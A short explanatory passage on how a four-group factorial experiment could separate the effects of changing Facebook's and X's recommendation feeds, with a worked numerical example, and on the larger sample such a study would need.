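An experiment could separate the effect of each feed from their interaction by changing only Facebook's feed for some people, only X's for others, both for a third group and neither for a fourth. If these groups spend 32, 31, 36 and 30 minutes a day on X, respectively, the separate changes add 2 minutes and 1 minute. Both changes together would give 33 minutes if their effects simply added up, so the other 3 minutes come from the interaction.

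Estimating an interaction takes about four times as many participants as estimating the difference between two equal groups with the same precision. Quadrupling the size of Stray and colleagues' study would require more than 37,000 volunteers, which would still be too few to change what either company's recommender learns from everyone else.
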